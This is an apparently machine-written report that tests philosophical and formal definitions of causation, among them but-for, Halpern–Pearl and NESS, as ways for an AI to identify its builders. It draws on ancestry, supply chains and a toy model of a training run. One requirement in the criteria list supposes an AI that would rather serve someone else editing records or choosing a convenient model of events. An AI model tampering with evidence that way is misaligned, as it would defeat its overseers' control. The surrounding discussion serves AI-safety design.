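# Who made this AI? Causal tests for picking an AI's creators out of everyone who contributed to it

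## Why a causal history contains almost everyone

In ordinary speech, the creators of an artificial intelligence are the people who designed it, wrote its code, trained it and decided that it should exist. Some proposals in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, would have a system act on behalf of its creators and work out for itself who they are. One way to do that is to define the creators as whoever caused the AI to exist.

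Far too many people count as causes of an AI. It exists because engineers trained it, but also because investors paid the engineers, a factory made the chips, miners dug up the metal in the chips, and all of these people had parents. In this report, *builders* means the people whom the phrase "the people who built this AI" ordinarily picks out. A test over-includes when it counts non-builders and under-includes when it misses builders. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed tests that sort the causes of an event by their place in a formal model, their share of responsibility, how abnormal they were, how close they were to the effect, what the person intended, or how finely they shaped the result. Most of these tests had other purposes, such as deciding who pays for an accident. It is far from obvious that any of them can be used to identify the builders without an arbitrary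 cutoff.

### Why define people by what they caused

Suppose an engineer wants an AI to serve Alice. The engineer could supply her name or a set of photographs and train the AI to serve whatever matches them. The AI then has a link between a pattern in its data and some element of its model of the world. Other things can match the pattern, such as a namesake, an impostor with Alice's password, or a good fake video. The model can also change. An AI that learns more physics may end up describing everything in terms of particles or computations, with no single element that corresponds to Alice, so the old instruction no longer refers to anything definite. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains.

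A causal definition looks more robust. It starts from the AI itself, the one object the AI can always identify, and traces back to whatever caused it. Any decent model of the world, even one built from unfamiliar concepts, will include some account of how the AI came to be running. A forger who copies Alice's face still cannot make it true that the forger wrote the code, and nothing anyone does after the AI exists can change who caused it. These are the attractions of PreDCA, a protocol by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI searches for the agents that could have prevented it from existing.

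In 2001, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described an early relative of this idea, a design feature he called causal validity semantics. Its main purpose was to correct errors. An AI with this feature would treat its goals and code as the end of a causal chain that runs back through the programmers' keystrokes to their idea of the system they meant to make. A typo, a bug or a bit flipped by radiation would be an "extraneous" cause that interfered with this chain, and the AI would repair the damage by restoring what the programmers had intended. If the programmers later decided that the whole design was a mistake, the AI should be able to agree with them and rewrite itself.

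That is nearly a causal definition of the builders, but Yudkowsky took it as known who the programmers were and used the causal chain to work out what they meant. He also denied that the chain proves that an AI ought to follow human orders. He did recognize how many causes there are, and his account of what the first such AI would depend on includes the programming team, the people who funded it, the outsiders who chose not to interfere, and the fact that no asteroid hit the Earth. His central rule, that an effect cannot have more validity than its causes, has a form of the same difficulty. Tracing the causes back leads to a time before life on Earth, when nothing could have had any validity to pass on. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule had no stopping point and that he was unsure how to supply one. He hoped that the AI could correct his answer.

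### Causal history, but-for causes and light cones

The *causal history* of an event is all the events that causally contributed to it, however remotely. How many events that includes depends on what counts as contributing. The simplest definition uses the *but-for cause*, a legal term for an event without which the effect would not have happened. For example, if the AI would not exist unless the chief designer had drawn up the plans, then drawing them up was a but-for cause of the AI.

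The philosopher David Lewis built an influential theory of causation on this kind of dependence. In its original form, from 1973, one event causes another if the second depends on the first, or if they are joined by a chain of events that each depend on the one before. The chain can be any length. So if the plans depended on the designer's birth, and that birth depended on a great-grandmother's move to a particular town in 1890, the move is a cause of the AI in the same sense as the plans are.

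*Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock 2003), a critique of the search for a single causal relation, quotes Lewis's remark that he was sure he had caused a great many people to die, since his acts are "connected to their deaths by long chains of causal dependence". Lewis did not believe that he had killed anyone. Killing someone takes more than being a distant cause of their death, and building an AI presumably takes more than being a distant cause of it, so a test for an AI's creators has to specify what else is required.

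An event's *past light cone* is even wider than its causal history. In physics, this is the set of all events from which a signal travelling no faster than light could have reached a given place and time. The Sun as it was ten minutes ago is in the past light cone of anything happening on Earth now, but the Sun as it is at this instant is not, because its light takes about eight minutes to arrive. The cone contains everything that could have influenced the event, including many things that did not.

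All of this concerns *actual* causation, in which one particular event caused another, as opposed to *general* causation, which concerns laws and tendencies. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, and it can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer had a different cause. Finding the builders of one AI means finding the particular events that led to it, which we can't identify from a general claim such as "Training runs produce AIs."

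Hitchcock's example of a forest fire shows why the search is hard. Somebody tossed a lit cigarette, there had been a drought, and the air contained oxygen. Police officers will call the cigarette "the" cause and meteorologists will call the drought "the" cause, because their interests differ, but philosophers have learned to treat all three as genuine causes. If the philosophers are right, people who say that the engineers made the AI and the miners did not may likewise be selecting from a long list of causes on grounds that are not causal. An AI with different interests, or almost none, would have no reason to make the same selection.

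Hitchcock goes further and argues that there are several relations of dependence between events, each useful for some purposes, and that none of them is *the* causal relation. He calls the attempt to single one out a wild goose chase. Causal definitions were appealing because the causes of an AI's existence seemed to be a plain fact that any good model of the world would contain. On Hitchcock's view there are many such facts, one for each relation, so "serve whoever caused you" doesn't refer to anyone in particular until the designer specifies the relation.

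### Suppliers

In *I, Pencil*, Read (1958) traced the origins of an ordinary wooden pencil to make a point about free markets. The cedar comes from Oregon and northern California, so his list of contributors includes the loggers, the people who made their saws and rope, and the cooks in their camps. Read reckoned that thousands of people had a hand in each cup of coffee the loggers drank. The list also includes the sweepers at the mill, the men who poured concrete for the dam that powered the mill, the graphite miners in Ceylon, and the lighthouse keepers who guided the ships that carried the graphite. Read put the total at "millions". He anticipated the objection that including a coffee picker in Brazil went too far, but he still included the picker.

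Read's figure is a guess, and he wrote as an advocate, but his method of tracing each input back to the people who supplied it is sound. Applied to computing hardware, it gives numbers of a similar order. Crawford and Joler (2018), in *Anatomy of an AI System*, mapped everything that goes into an Amazon Echo, the speaker people use to talk to the Alexa voice assistant. Intel, a large chip manufacturer, had more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries. If each supplier had fifty employees, that would be about 950,000 people for one chip company. Apple's devices used parts from more than 750 supplier sites in 30 countries. Crawford and Joler estimated that hundreds of thousands of workers are involved before a product reaches the assembly line, and unlike Read, they did not include the people who grew the workers' food.

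These figures are from 2018 and concern consumer electronics. The chips that train large AI models come from the same kind of industry. One company designs the chip, another fabricates it, and others make the fabricator's machines, so there is no reason to expect a shorter list.

The same map shows how hard it would be for anyone, including an AI, to write the list down. Intel needed more than four years to understand its own supply line well enough to be sure that its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Smelters mix newly mined metal with recycled metal, which makes it almost impossible to trace a mineral to its source. A criterion for builders should therefore not require the AI to identify individual miners, whether or not it counts miners as builders.

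AI systems also have suppliers that pencils lack. Amazon uses recordings of Echo owners' requests to improve the system, so Crawford and Joler describe the owner as at once a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product. Other people label training data for low pay. Crawford and Joler place the accumulated record of human knowledge at the bottom of their map. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, so everyone whose writing went into that text contributed to what the model is like. Some of these people arguably had more effect on the finished system than the person who ordered the servers, but almost nobody would call them its builders.

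### Ancestors

Every builder has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, and would not exist without every one of them. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation, so there are 2^*k* places *k* generations back. *Zen and deep evolution* calculates that going back a thousand years, or forty generations of twenty-five years each, gives 1,099,511,627,776 places. About 50 million people lived in Europe at the time. A person of European descent therefore has over 20,000 times as many places in their family tree as there were Europeans, so the same people must appear in it many times.

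They must also turn up in other people's trees. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang worked out how soon this happens in a population that stays at *N* people and in which anyone is equally likely to have children with anyone else. Going back log₂ *N* generations, each living person has *N* lines of ancestry. One generation earlier each has 2*N* lines, then 4*N*, all running through only *N* people, so the trees almost certainly overlap. Chang proved that in a large population, everybody's most recent common ancestor lived very close to log₂ *N* generations ago. *Research on Ancestry*, a summary by his collaborator Steve Olson, gives this as about 500 years for a population of a million and only 750 for a billion.

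A second date, somewhat further back at about 1.77 × log₂ *N* generations ago, matters more here. Everyone in the population at that time is either an ancestor of everyone now alive or an ancestor of no one now alive. For a million people, this is about 35 generations ago, or under 900 years. Geneticists call it the identical ancestors point, because before it all living people have exactly the same ancestors.

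Real people do not choose partners at random from the whole planet, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built models in which most people stay within their own group and only a few migrate. This moves the dates back, but not by much. *Realistic calculation of the date of our most recent common ancestor* (2006) reports that in one set of their simulations, the most recent common ancestor lived around 55 CE and the identical ancestors point fell around 2,000 BCE. With more conservative assumptions about migration, the dates were 1,415 BCE and 5,353 BCE.

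These results come from a simulation, and nobody knows the true migration rates. Later evidence suggests that, if anything, the modellers assumed too little migration. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, reviewing the work in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, points to South Asian ancestry that reached Aboriginal Australians within the last several thousand years and to South American ancestry among Polynesians. Geneticists could detect neither in 2004. Tasmania is the hardest case for the theory, because rising seas cut it off some 12,000 years ago and it apparently stayed isolated until European ships arrived. But disease and colonial violence killed so many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the nineteenth century that all of their living descendants also have ancestors from elsewhere.

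Genetic data from Europe support this directly. Ralph and Coop (2013), in *The Geography of Recent Genetic Ancestry across Europe*, looked for long stretches of DNA that pairs of Europeans had inherited from the same person. Two people living at least 2,000 kilometres apart shared on average about 1/32 of a genetic common ancestor from the last 1,000 years, about one from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago, and more than ten from 2,000 to 3,000 years ago. These counts include only the small minority of common ancestors whose DNA survived in both people.

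Suppose an AI lab has one engineer from Norway and another from Japan. Before the identical ancestors point, the two have the same ancestors, but how often each ancestor appears differs between their family trees. In a simulation by Rohde, a present-day Japanese person traced over 88 per cent of their ancestry in 5,000 BCE to Japan and about 0.0005 per cent to Norway. The AI's causal history contains every person from before the identical ancestors point who has any living descendants. It would contain the same people if the lab had hired two other engineers, or two plumbers. Because this part of the causal history is the same for builders and non-builders, it can't be used to tell them apart.

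Counting only ancestors who physically passed something on to a person would shorten the list, but the excluded ancestors would still belong to that person's causal history. *Genes and queens* gives the arithmetic for William the Conqueror, who lived roughly 33 generations ago. The DNA inherited from a given ancestor halves on average with each generation, which leaves less than one letter of a genome of 3,200 million. Hawks adds that most people alive today probably carry no DNA at all from the most recent common ancestor. But if William had died in infancy, his descendants would not have been born, whether or not any of his DNA survives in them.

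The causal history also includes people with no living descendants. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in the 1980s that who gets conceived depends on exact timing. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So anyone who affected when a builder was conceived, by stopping to talk to the parents or driving their train slowly, is a but-for cause of that builder. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born if there had been no railways. The same holds for each earlier generation. A childless trader in 3,000 BCE who kept one of the Norwegian engineer's ancestors haggling until dark is as much a part of the AI's causal history as the ancestor is.

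### People who could have stopped it

An AI also depends on what people refrained from doing. A regulator could have refused a permit, the lab's main investor could have withdrawn, a rival could have hired away half the team, or a neighbour could have burned down the data centre. If any of them had done so, the AI would not exist, so their inaction passes the but-for test as clearly as the engineers' work does.

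Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can be a cause. Some argue that it cannot, because an omission is the absence of an event and an absence cannot act on anything. This view implies that a gardener who lets the plants die by not watering them has not caused their death, which few people will accept. A stock objection to the opposite view is that the Queen of England did not water the plants either, and they would have lived if she had. If failing to water them is enough, she is also a cause of their death.

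A test for builders that excludes omissions needs a way to separate doing from not doing, and the bare causal facts don't provide one, because the same behaviour can be described as either. When a board of directors approves a project because no member objects, we can say that the members decided to approve it or that they did nothing. The same is true of an engineer who determines one of the system's important features by leaving a setting at its default. Since building is something people do, excluding omissions would rightly remove the regulator, the rival and the neighbour, who merely failed to interfere, but under some descriptions it would also remove the engineer.

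### Being in the past and making a difference

Somebody who ate breakfast in Lima the day before a training run in California is in the past light cone of the resulting AI, because light from the breakfast had time to get there. But nothing about the AI depended on the breakfast. A test of whether a person made a difference is therefore narrower than the light cone, though it may still be too broad to pick out the AI's creators.

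Asking for a difference narrows the list of contributors in the wrong place. It removes contemporaries of the AI who had nothing to do with it, provided that omissions do not count, but hardly anyone from the distant past. The Lima breakfast drops out because it was too recent for its effects to spread to California. A breakfast in 1850 has had well over a century and a half to alter who met whom and when, and through Parfit's timing effect it has very likely changed which people were later born.

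The but-for test can also exclude the people who built the AI. Suppose Ann starts the training run, but if she had been ill that day, her colleague Bo would have started the same run with the same code. The AI would have existed either way, so by the but-for test Ann's pressing the key was not a cause. Neither was anything Bo did, since he only stood by. This is a standard problem for theories of causation, and Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their formal test of actual causation in large part to deal with it. Yudkowsky had noticed the same problem in 2001 and distinguished *historical dependency*, which concerns who actually hit the keys, from *sensitivity*, which concerns whether a different person would have hit the same ones. The but-for test measures sensitivity, although "Who built it?" sounds like a question about historical dependency.

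Whether someone made a difference also depends on how we describe the effect. If the effect is that an AI with roughly these abilities exists, then no single tantalum miner made a difference, because another miner's ore would have worked. If the effect is that this exact AI exists, with exactly these weights (the numbers that training adjusts), then far more people made a difference, including whoever wrote one forum post in the training data and whoever delayed a delivery of chips, if the delay changed the order in which the system processed its examples. Both descriptions are true of the same event, and a designer who says "whoever caused you to exist" hasn't specified which one applies.

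### What a good criterion would have to do

These failures suggest what to ask of any proposed test.

1. *It includes the builders.* The people who designed and trained the AI should be on the list even if others stood ready to replace them. "Builder" is a vague word, and a test may reasonably waver over the investor or the head of the data team. It may not waver over Ann.
2. *It excludes ancestors, bystanders and remote suppliers.* Someone might reply that a long list does no harm, since an AI ought to serve all of humanity anyway. But that is a different goal, which needs no theory of causation, and a causal history would be a strange way to arrive at it. Most of the people in one are dead, and it leaves out everyone not yet born.
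3. *It needs no unexplained cutoff.* A rule that counts only causes from the last ten years would get rid of William the Conqueror. It would also need a reason for ten, and if the reason is that ten gives the list the designer already had in mind, then the designer's list is doing the work.
4. *It gives the same answer when someone describes the same facts differently.* Nobody should become a builder because the description mentions exact weights, or stop being one because it treats a team as a single unit, or records a decision as a failure to object.
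5. *The AI can apply it and cannot change its result.* The test has to run on evidence that an AI could actually obtain, which rules out tracing every gram of metal. And although the past is fixed, records of the past are not. An AI that would rather serve someone else, or an outsider who would like to be served, must not be able to alter the answer by editing the files or by choosing a convenient model of what happened.

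A criterion that picked out everyone in the past light cone would meet all of these requirements except the second. The but-for test does worse because it can exclude Ann, it includes the great-grandmother who moved in 1890, and its answer depends on how we describe the effect.

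## The Halpern–Pearl test for actual causes

Ann started the training run, but Bo stood ready to start it in her place, so the but-for test didn't count her as a cause of the AI. In the standard version of this problem, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered a moment later. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw was not a cause of the shattering, though nearly everyone thinks it was.

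In *Causes and Explanations* (2000, revised 2005), Halpern and Pearl proposed running the but-for test in a slightly altered situation. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy. But if Suzy had not thrown, it would have depended on Billy, and nobody wants to say that Billy broke the bottle. So a definition has to specify which alterations it permits. Halpern and Pearl gave one answer in 2001 and another in 2005, and Halpern alone gave a third in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still ranks these definitions as the most influential account of actual causation, in a field where new proposals and counterexamples keep appearing.

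### Models, contexts and interventions

All three definitions use a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. The values of *exogenous* variables come from outside the model, while each *endogenous* variable has an equation that determines its value. A *context* is a setting of the exogenous variables. If the equations contain no loops, a context determines the values of all the endogenous variables, because we can solve the equations one after another.

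The model for the bottle has five endogenous variables, each equal to 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not. ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. In the context where both children throw, ST and BT are 1. The other equations are:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Solving them gives SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

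The equals sign works as it does in a computer program, assigning the value on the right to the variable on the left. Changing ST therefore changes SH, but changing SH directly leaves ST alone. An *intervention* makes this kind of direct change by replacing one variable's equation with a fixed value and keeping all the other equations. The notation [ST ← 0](BS = 1) means that the bottle would still shatter if something stopped Suzy from throwing. That is true here, because SH becomes 0 and Billy's rock then hits.

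Halpern and Pearl argue that their definition isn't circular, even though it defines causes with equations that already encode causal knowledge. They say the equations contain general knowledge, such as that lightning can start fires, and the definition uses it to find the causes of one particular fire.

Only endogenous variables can be causes. If a model of a forest fire leaves oxygen in the background, oxygen cannot be a cause of that fire. Likewise, anyone the modeller leaves out, including a builder, cannot be a cause of the AI. The next section discusses how much depends on this choice.

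### Three conditions, in three versions

Let φ be the effect, and let X = x be the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold.

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2.** Changing X would have prevented φ, under some permitted alteration of the situation.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

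AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the main condition, and the only one that changed between versions of the definition.

In the original version of 2001, we divide the endogenous variables into two groups. Z contains X and, roughly, the route by which X led to φ. W contains everything else. The condition has two parts:

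- (a) There are values x′ for X and w for W such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. In words, with W set to w, changing X to x′ prevents the effect.
- (b) With X at its actual value and W still at w, φ happens, even if we reset any of the variables in Z to their actual values.

The values w need not be the actual ones, so in part (a) we can suppose that Billy never threw, and Suzy passes. Part (b) rules out Billy, whose case requires supposing that Suzy never threw. BH was actually 0, and when we reset it to 0, the bottle survives even though Billy throws, so part (b) fails and Billy is not a cause.

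Pearl and Mark Hopkins then found a case that the original definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a second guard fires it, or if a third guard loads and fires his own. In fact, the first guard loads the gun, the second does not shoot, and the third loads and fires his own. The original definition counts the first guard's loading as a cause of death because, if we imagine that the second guard fired and the third did not, the death depends on whether the first guard loaded the gun. The updated version of 2005 requires part (b) to hold even when only some of the imagined changes to W are in force. If we imagine only that the third guard did not fire, the prisoner lives even though the first guard loaded the gun, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

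This made part (b) more complicated, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that the complication has no principled defence. Halpern presents part (b) as requiring that the cause be sufficient for the effect, but he doesn't argue that it captures sufficiency. The justification for the more complicated version is that it gives better answers on the examples.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, got rid of part (b) altogether. When we explain why Suzy broke the bottle, he observed, we point to something that actually happened: her rock hit and Billy's did not. So the modified version permits no imaginary settings. We may choose any set of variables W, but we must hold them at the values w* that they really had:

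(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle survives if we hold BH at 0 and take away her throw. No choice of W works for Billy's throw, since Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, so his throw is not a cause. If a cause under this definition consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them *part of a cause*.

The modified definition avoids counting some losing voters as causes of the result. Suppose a lab's board votes 17 to 2 to build an AI instead of funding another project. Under all three definitions, the two dissenters are not causes of the AI. But if the ballot had also listed a third project, which got no votes, the dissenters would be causes under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. These definitions let us consider what would have happened if eight of the majority had voted for the third project, leaving nine votes for the AI. If one dissenter had then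 joined those eight, the vote would have been tied at nine each, so in that scenario the dissenter's actual vote lets the AI win. The modified definition doesn't allow this reasoning, because nobody in the majority actually switched. Halpern credits the original example, which has ordinary candidates, to Jonathan Livengood.

Halpern does not claim to have proved that his modified definition is the right one, and he knows of no convincing way to prove that about any definition. The modified definition is at least easier to compute than the original. Deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so the time any known method needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Under the original, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*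 (2026) applies the modified definition to an explicit pool of candidates. That is sensible engineering, but in a search for an AI's builders, whoever chooses the pool has already done much of the selecting.

An AI that changes how it describes the world could still use the test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates the conditions without variables or equations, so they apply in any framework that supports claims about what would have happened if an event had not occurred. In this form, AC2 requires some true statement τ such that, if the cause had been absent and τ had still been true, the effect would have been absent too.

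### A small model of a training run

The *training-run model* contains an ancestor, a boss, a team with one person to spare, more money than necessary and a supplier with a backup. The lead researcher L exists only because the ancestor A had a child. L orders the run. Three engineers, E1, E2 and E3, work on it, although any two would have been enough. The investors V1 and V2 each put up enough money to pay for all of it. The supplier F1 delivers the chips. A second supplier, F2, would have delivered them if F1 had not. Three equations describe this:

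- L = A
- F2 = not F1
- AI = L and (at least two of E1, E2, E3) and (V1 or V2) and (F1 or F2)

In the actual context, A had the child, all three engineers worked, both investors paid and F1 delivered, so L = 1, F2 = 0 and AI = 1.

A and L are the easy cases because both are but-for causes of the AI. If L is set to 0, nobody orders the run, so there is no AI. If A is set to 0, L is also 0, and again there is no AI. The modified definition therefore counts both as causes with W empty.

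F1's delivery is not a but-for cause, because F2 would have delivered the chips instead. But F2 actually delivered nothing, so the test lets us hold F2 at 0. If we then set F1 to 0, there are no chips and no AI, so F1's delivery is a cause. Ann also counts as a cause, because the AI depends on her when we hold fixed that Bo did not start the run.

F2 is not a cause, since turning its non-delivery into a delivery could hardly prevent the AI. Its readiness to deliver, which might be considered its contribution, is not even part of a cause. To test this, we can add a variable for readiness, so that F2 delivers if it is ready and F1 fails. Removing the readiness changes nothing while F1 delivers. Removing both the readiness and F1's delivery does prevent the AI, but this pair violates AC3, because F1's delivery is already a cause by itself.

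By contrast, no engineer is a cause alone. Without E1, the other two still finish the job, whatever facts we hold fixed. If E1 and E2 are both missing, only one engineer is left and the run fails, so {E1, E2} is a cause. The same reasoning applies to {E1, E3} and {E2, E3}, so each engineer is part of two causes. The investors are like the lightning strike and the arsonist's match in Halpern's forest fire example. Either is enough to start the fire, so only the two together form a cause.

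Under the older definitions, every engineer and investor is a cause outright. If E2 had stayed at home, the AI would have depended on E1, and restoring E2 would not prevent the AI from being made, so both parts of AC2 hold for E1. The same argument shows that V1 is a cause, if we suppose that V2 had not paid.

| Contributor | But-for cause? | 2001 and 2005 definitions | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
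| A, the ancestor | Yes | Cause | Cause |
| L, the lead researcher | Yes | Cause | Cause |
| F1, the supplier | No | Cause | Cause, with F2's non-delivery held fixed |
| E1, E2, E3, the engineers | No | Each a cause | Each part of a cause |
| V1, V2, the investors | No | Each a cause | Each part of a cause |
| F2, the standby supplier | No | Not a cause | Not a cause |

A designer who adopts the 2015 definition therefore has to choose between two lists of builders. If only full causes count, the builders are a long-dead ancestor, the lead researcher and a chip supplier, but none of the engineers. Halpern notes that what we call causes in ordinary speech often correspond to parts of causes. If those parts count too, the builders are everybody except F2.

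The grading is also odd. F1 and E1 were equally replaceable, but F1 is a full cause and E1 is only part of one, because F1's replacement stayed idle while E1's was already working. If E3 had stayed home on call, E1 and E2 would each have been full causes while doing the same work. Halpern sees it as an advantage that his definition distinguishes cases where either contribution was enough from cases where both were necessary, and it may well be one for explaining a forest fire. But an engineer who helped build an AI is still one of its builders even if the lab hired one more engineer than it needed.

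The more generous list can also leave out people who took part. Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, describe a gang leader and an obedient henchman who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. The leader's shot is a but-for cause because without it neither would have fired, whereas the man would have died even if the henchman hadn't fired. The two shots together violate AC3, because the leader's shot is a cause on its own. The henchman's shot is therefore not even part of a cause, which the reviewers call morally intolerable. They add that making his obedience only probable does not help, since the probability that his shot was a cause is still zero.

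The training-run model gives this result after one small change. Suppose V2 pays only because V1 has paid, as when one fund waits for another to commit. V1 is now a full cause of the AI and V2 is no longer part of any cause, although V2 did pay and its money would have covered the whole run. Or suppose that one engineer would have been enough, and that E2 and E3 joined because E1 did. E2 and E3 are then not part of any cause of the AI, even though they helped train it. The 2001 and 2005 definitions would still count them as causes, because those definitions let us imagine E2 working without E1.

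### Why necessary ancestors always pass

Two of Halpern's results explain most of the table. His Theorem 2.3 shows that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older definitions. Switching to the modified definition can therefore shorten the list of contributors but never lengthen it. In the original training-run model, the list stays the same and only the labels change.

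Proposition 2.2, which matters more, shows that every but-for cause is an actual cause under all three definitions. This is because, if changing X alone prevents the effect, we can leave W empty, and the first part of AC2 holds in every version. The second part, where there is one, also holds, because resetting variables to the values they already have changes nothing.

Halpern and Pearl built their test to recover causes that the but-for test misses, such as Suzy's throw. By Proposition 2.2, it also keeps every cause that the but-for test finds. Idle backups such as F2 and Bo are still excluded. The great-grandmother who moved to a particular town in 1890 still counts as a cause, provided that the model has a variable for her move and the AI would not otherwise have existed. So does the regulator who could have refused a permit. If we add a variable for the refusal, its actual value is 0,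 and changing it to 1 prevents the AI. It makes no difference that the regulator did nothing, because the definition treats a 0 exactly as it treats a 1.

### Chains of causes

Lewis made causation transitive by definition, so if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. In his theory, the long chain of causes between an ancestor and an AI therefore cannot break. It can break under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, which do not guarantee transitivity, and there are good examples of transitivity failing.

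Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* discusses two counterexamples to transitivity. In one, a patient has a serious but nonfatal disease. Monday's doctor treats him, so Tuesday's doctor does not. One dose of the medicine is harmless, but two are lethal. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's doctor to hold back, and holding back kept the patient alive. Yet Monday's treatment did not keep him alive, since without it he would have had his one dose on Tuesday. In the other, a dog bites the right hand of a man who is about to detonate a bomb, so he presses the button with his left. The bite caused the left-handed press and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion.

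Halpern then proves that a chain of two but-for causes, from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to X₃, does carry through if two conditions hold:

- For every value that X₂ could take, some value of X₁ would bring it about.
- Every causal path from X₁ to X₃ goes through X₂.

The dog example fails the first condition because nothing the dog does or doesn't do would stop the man from pressing the button. The doctors example fails the second because Monday's dose also affects the patient directly.

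The chain from A to L to the AI satisfies both conditions. L has only two values, each produced by one of A's two values, and A affects the AI only through L. The conditions also hold if we add A's mother to the front of the chain, so she is a cause of the AI too. If we repeat this step forty times, an ancestor from about a thousand years ago also counts as a cause.

In a real family tree, somebody who lived a thousand years ago may be an ancestor of L, two of the engineers and an investor. There are then many paths from the ancestor to the AI, so the second condition fails. But the two conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and another of Halpern's results covers this case. It relies on a default, which here is that the ancestor, L and the AI don't exist if nothing is done. If there is no L without the ancestor, and no AI with neither of them, then the ancestor is a but-for cause of the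 AI however many paths there are. Extra paths can break the chain only if their effects cancel out, as when hot weather raises a person's temperature but also causes sweating, which lowers it again. An extra line of descent to one of the engineers does not normally counteract the effect of the line to L.

Halpern thinks people believe causation is transitive because in ordinary life it usually is. His evidence is introspection and an informal poll of colleagues, but ancestry does seem to be one of the ordinary cases in which causation is transitive.

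Whether the test counts the ancestor, A, as a cause can depend on how we choose the variables. Suppose that if L had never been born, someone else would have led the lab and ordered the same run. One model, with the same structure as the dog bite, uses a single variable for who gave the order, with three values: L, the other person, or nobody. Without A, the other person gives the order and the AI exists anyway, so A is not a cause. L's order still is, because if nobody had given one there would have been no AI. This is the answer we wanted. But if L and the other person have separate variables, like the two suppliers in the training-run model, we may hold fixed that the other person gave no order. A is then a cause again, for the same reason as F1, even though both models describe the same facts.

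### Whether rival definitions do better

The main alternative in law is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. Beckers translated it into causal models in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). An event directly causes an effect if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the effect but would not be sufficient without the event. An event is a NESS cause if a chain of such direct causes connects it to the effect.

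This treats the engineers better. L's order, the work of E1 and E2, V1's money and F1's chips are together enough to produce the AI, but they are not enough without E1's work. So E1 is a cause, without any appeal to parts, even though E3 was there too. V1 and V2 are causes for the same reason, even if one of them followed the other.

The NESS test's advantage over the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is often only a difference in labels. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures in systems of many AI agents, proves a result for *monotone* models, in which an extra contribution can never undo the outcome. In these models, an event is a NESS cause exactly when it is part of a cause under the modified definition. The proof also shows how to convert between the two, starting from a list of the minimal sets of actual conditions that were enough for the effect. The modified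 definition's causes are the minimal sets that share at least one member with every set on that list.

The training-run model becomes monotone if we leave out F2. It then has six minimal sufficient sets, because there are three possible pairs of engineers and two possible investors. L belongs to all six, so L is a cause by itself. E1 is not, because some of the sets contain E2 and E3 instead. But every set contains E1 or E2, so those two together form a cause.

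NESS doesn't rule out ancestors. Wright's test makes causation transitive by definition, so because A is a direct cause of L's existence and L's order is a direct cause of the AI, A is a cause of the AI too. Transitivity also produces some very strange causes. Suppose F1 had gone bankrupt and F2 had supplied the chips. The bankruptcy would have caused F2's delivery and the delivery would have caused the AI, so F1's bankruptcy would be a cause of the AI. Similarly, in the bottle example, Suzy's not throwing would be a cause of the bottle's shattering, a verdict Beckers calls unacceptable.

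Beckers and Joost Vennekens had earlier proposed that a NESS cause should also make a difference, meaning that some alternative to it would not have been a NESS cause of the same effect. This condition excludes the bankruptcy, but it also excludes F1's delivery in the original story, because F1's failure to deliver would also have led to the AI, through F2. Beckers's 2020 definition, Counterfactual NESS, compares the routes by which an event and its alternative lead to the effect. F1's delivery counts as a cause because it led to the AI directly, whereas its failure would have done so through F2. The bankruptcy still does not count.

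Counterfactual NESS therefore gives the same eight names for the training-run model in a tidier way: A, L, F1, all the engineers and both investors, but not F2. Beckers also proves that every but-for cause is a cause under his definition, the one he wrote with Vennekens, and plain NESS, so what Proposition 2.2 implies for ancestors holds for these rival definitions too.

Other philosophers look for causes that *produce* their effects, as a thrown rock produces a broken bottle. Production sounds close to building, and if not acting produces nothing, it would also explain why the regulator who merely let the project go ahead is not a builder. But *Causes and Explanations* reports the philosopher Ned Hall's view that production is a transitive kind of causation and dependence is not. Parents literally produce their children, so transitivity would make the builders' ancestors producers of the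 AI too. Production accounts may also not be fully independent of the but-for test. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines causes by what each action in a single sequence contributed to the result, and justifies the definition with a modified but-for test.

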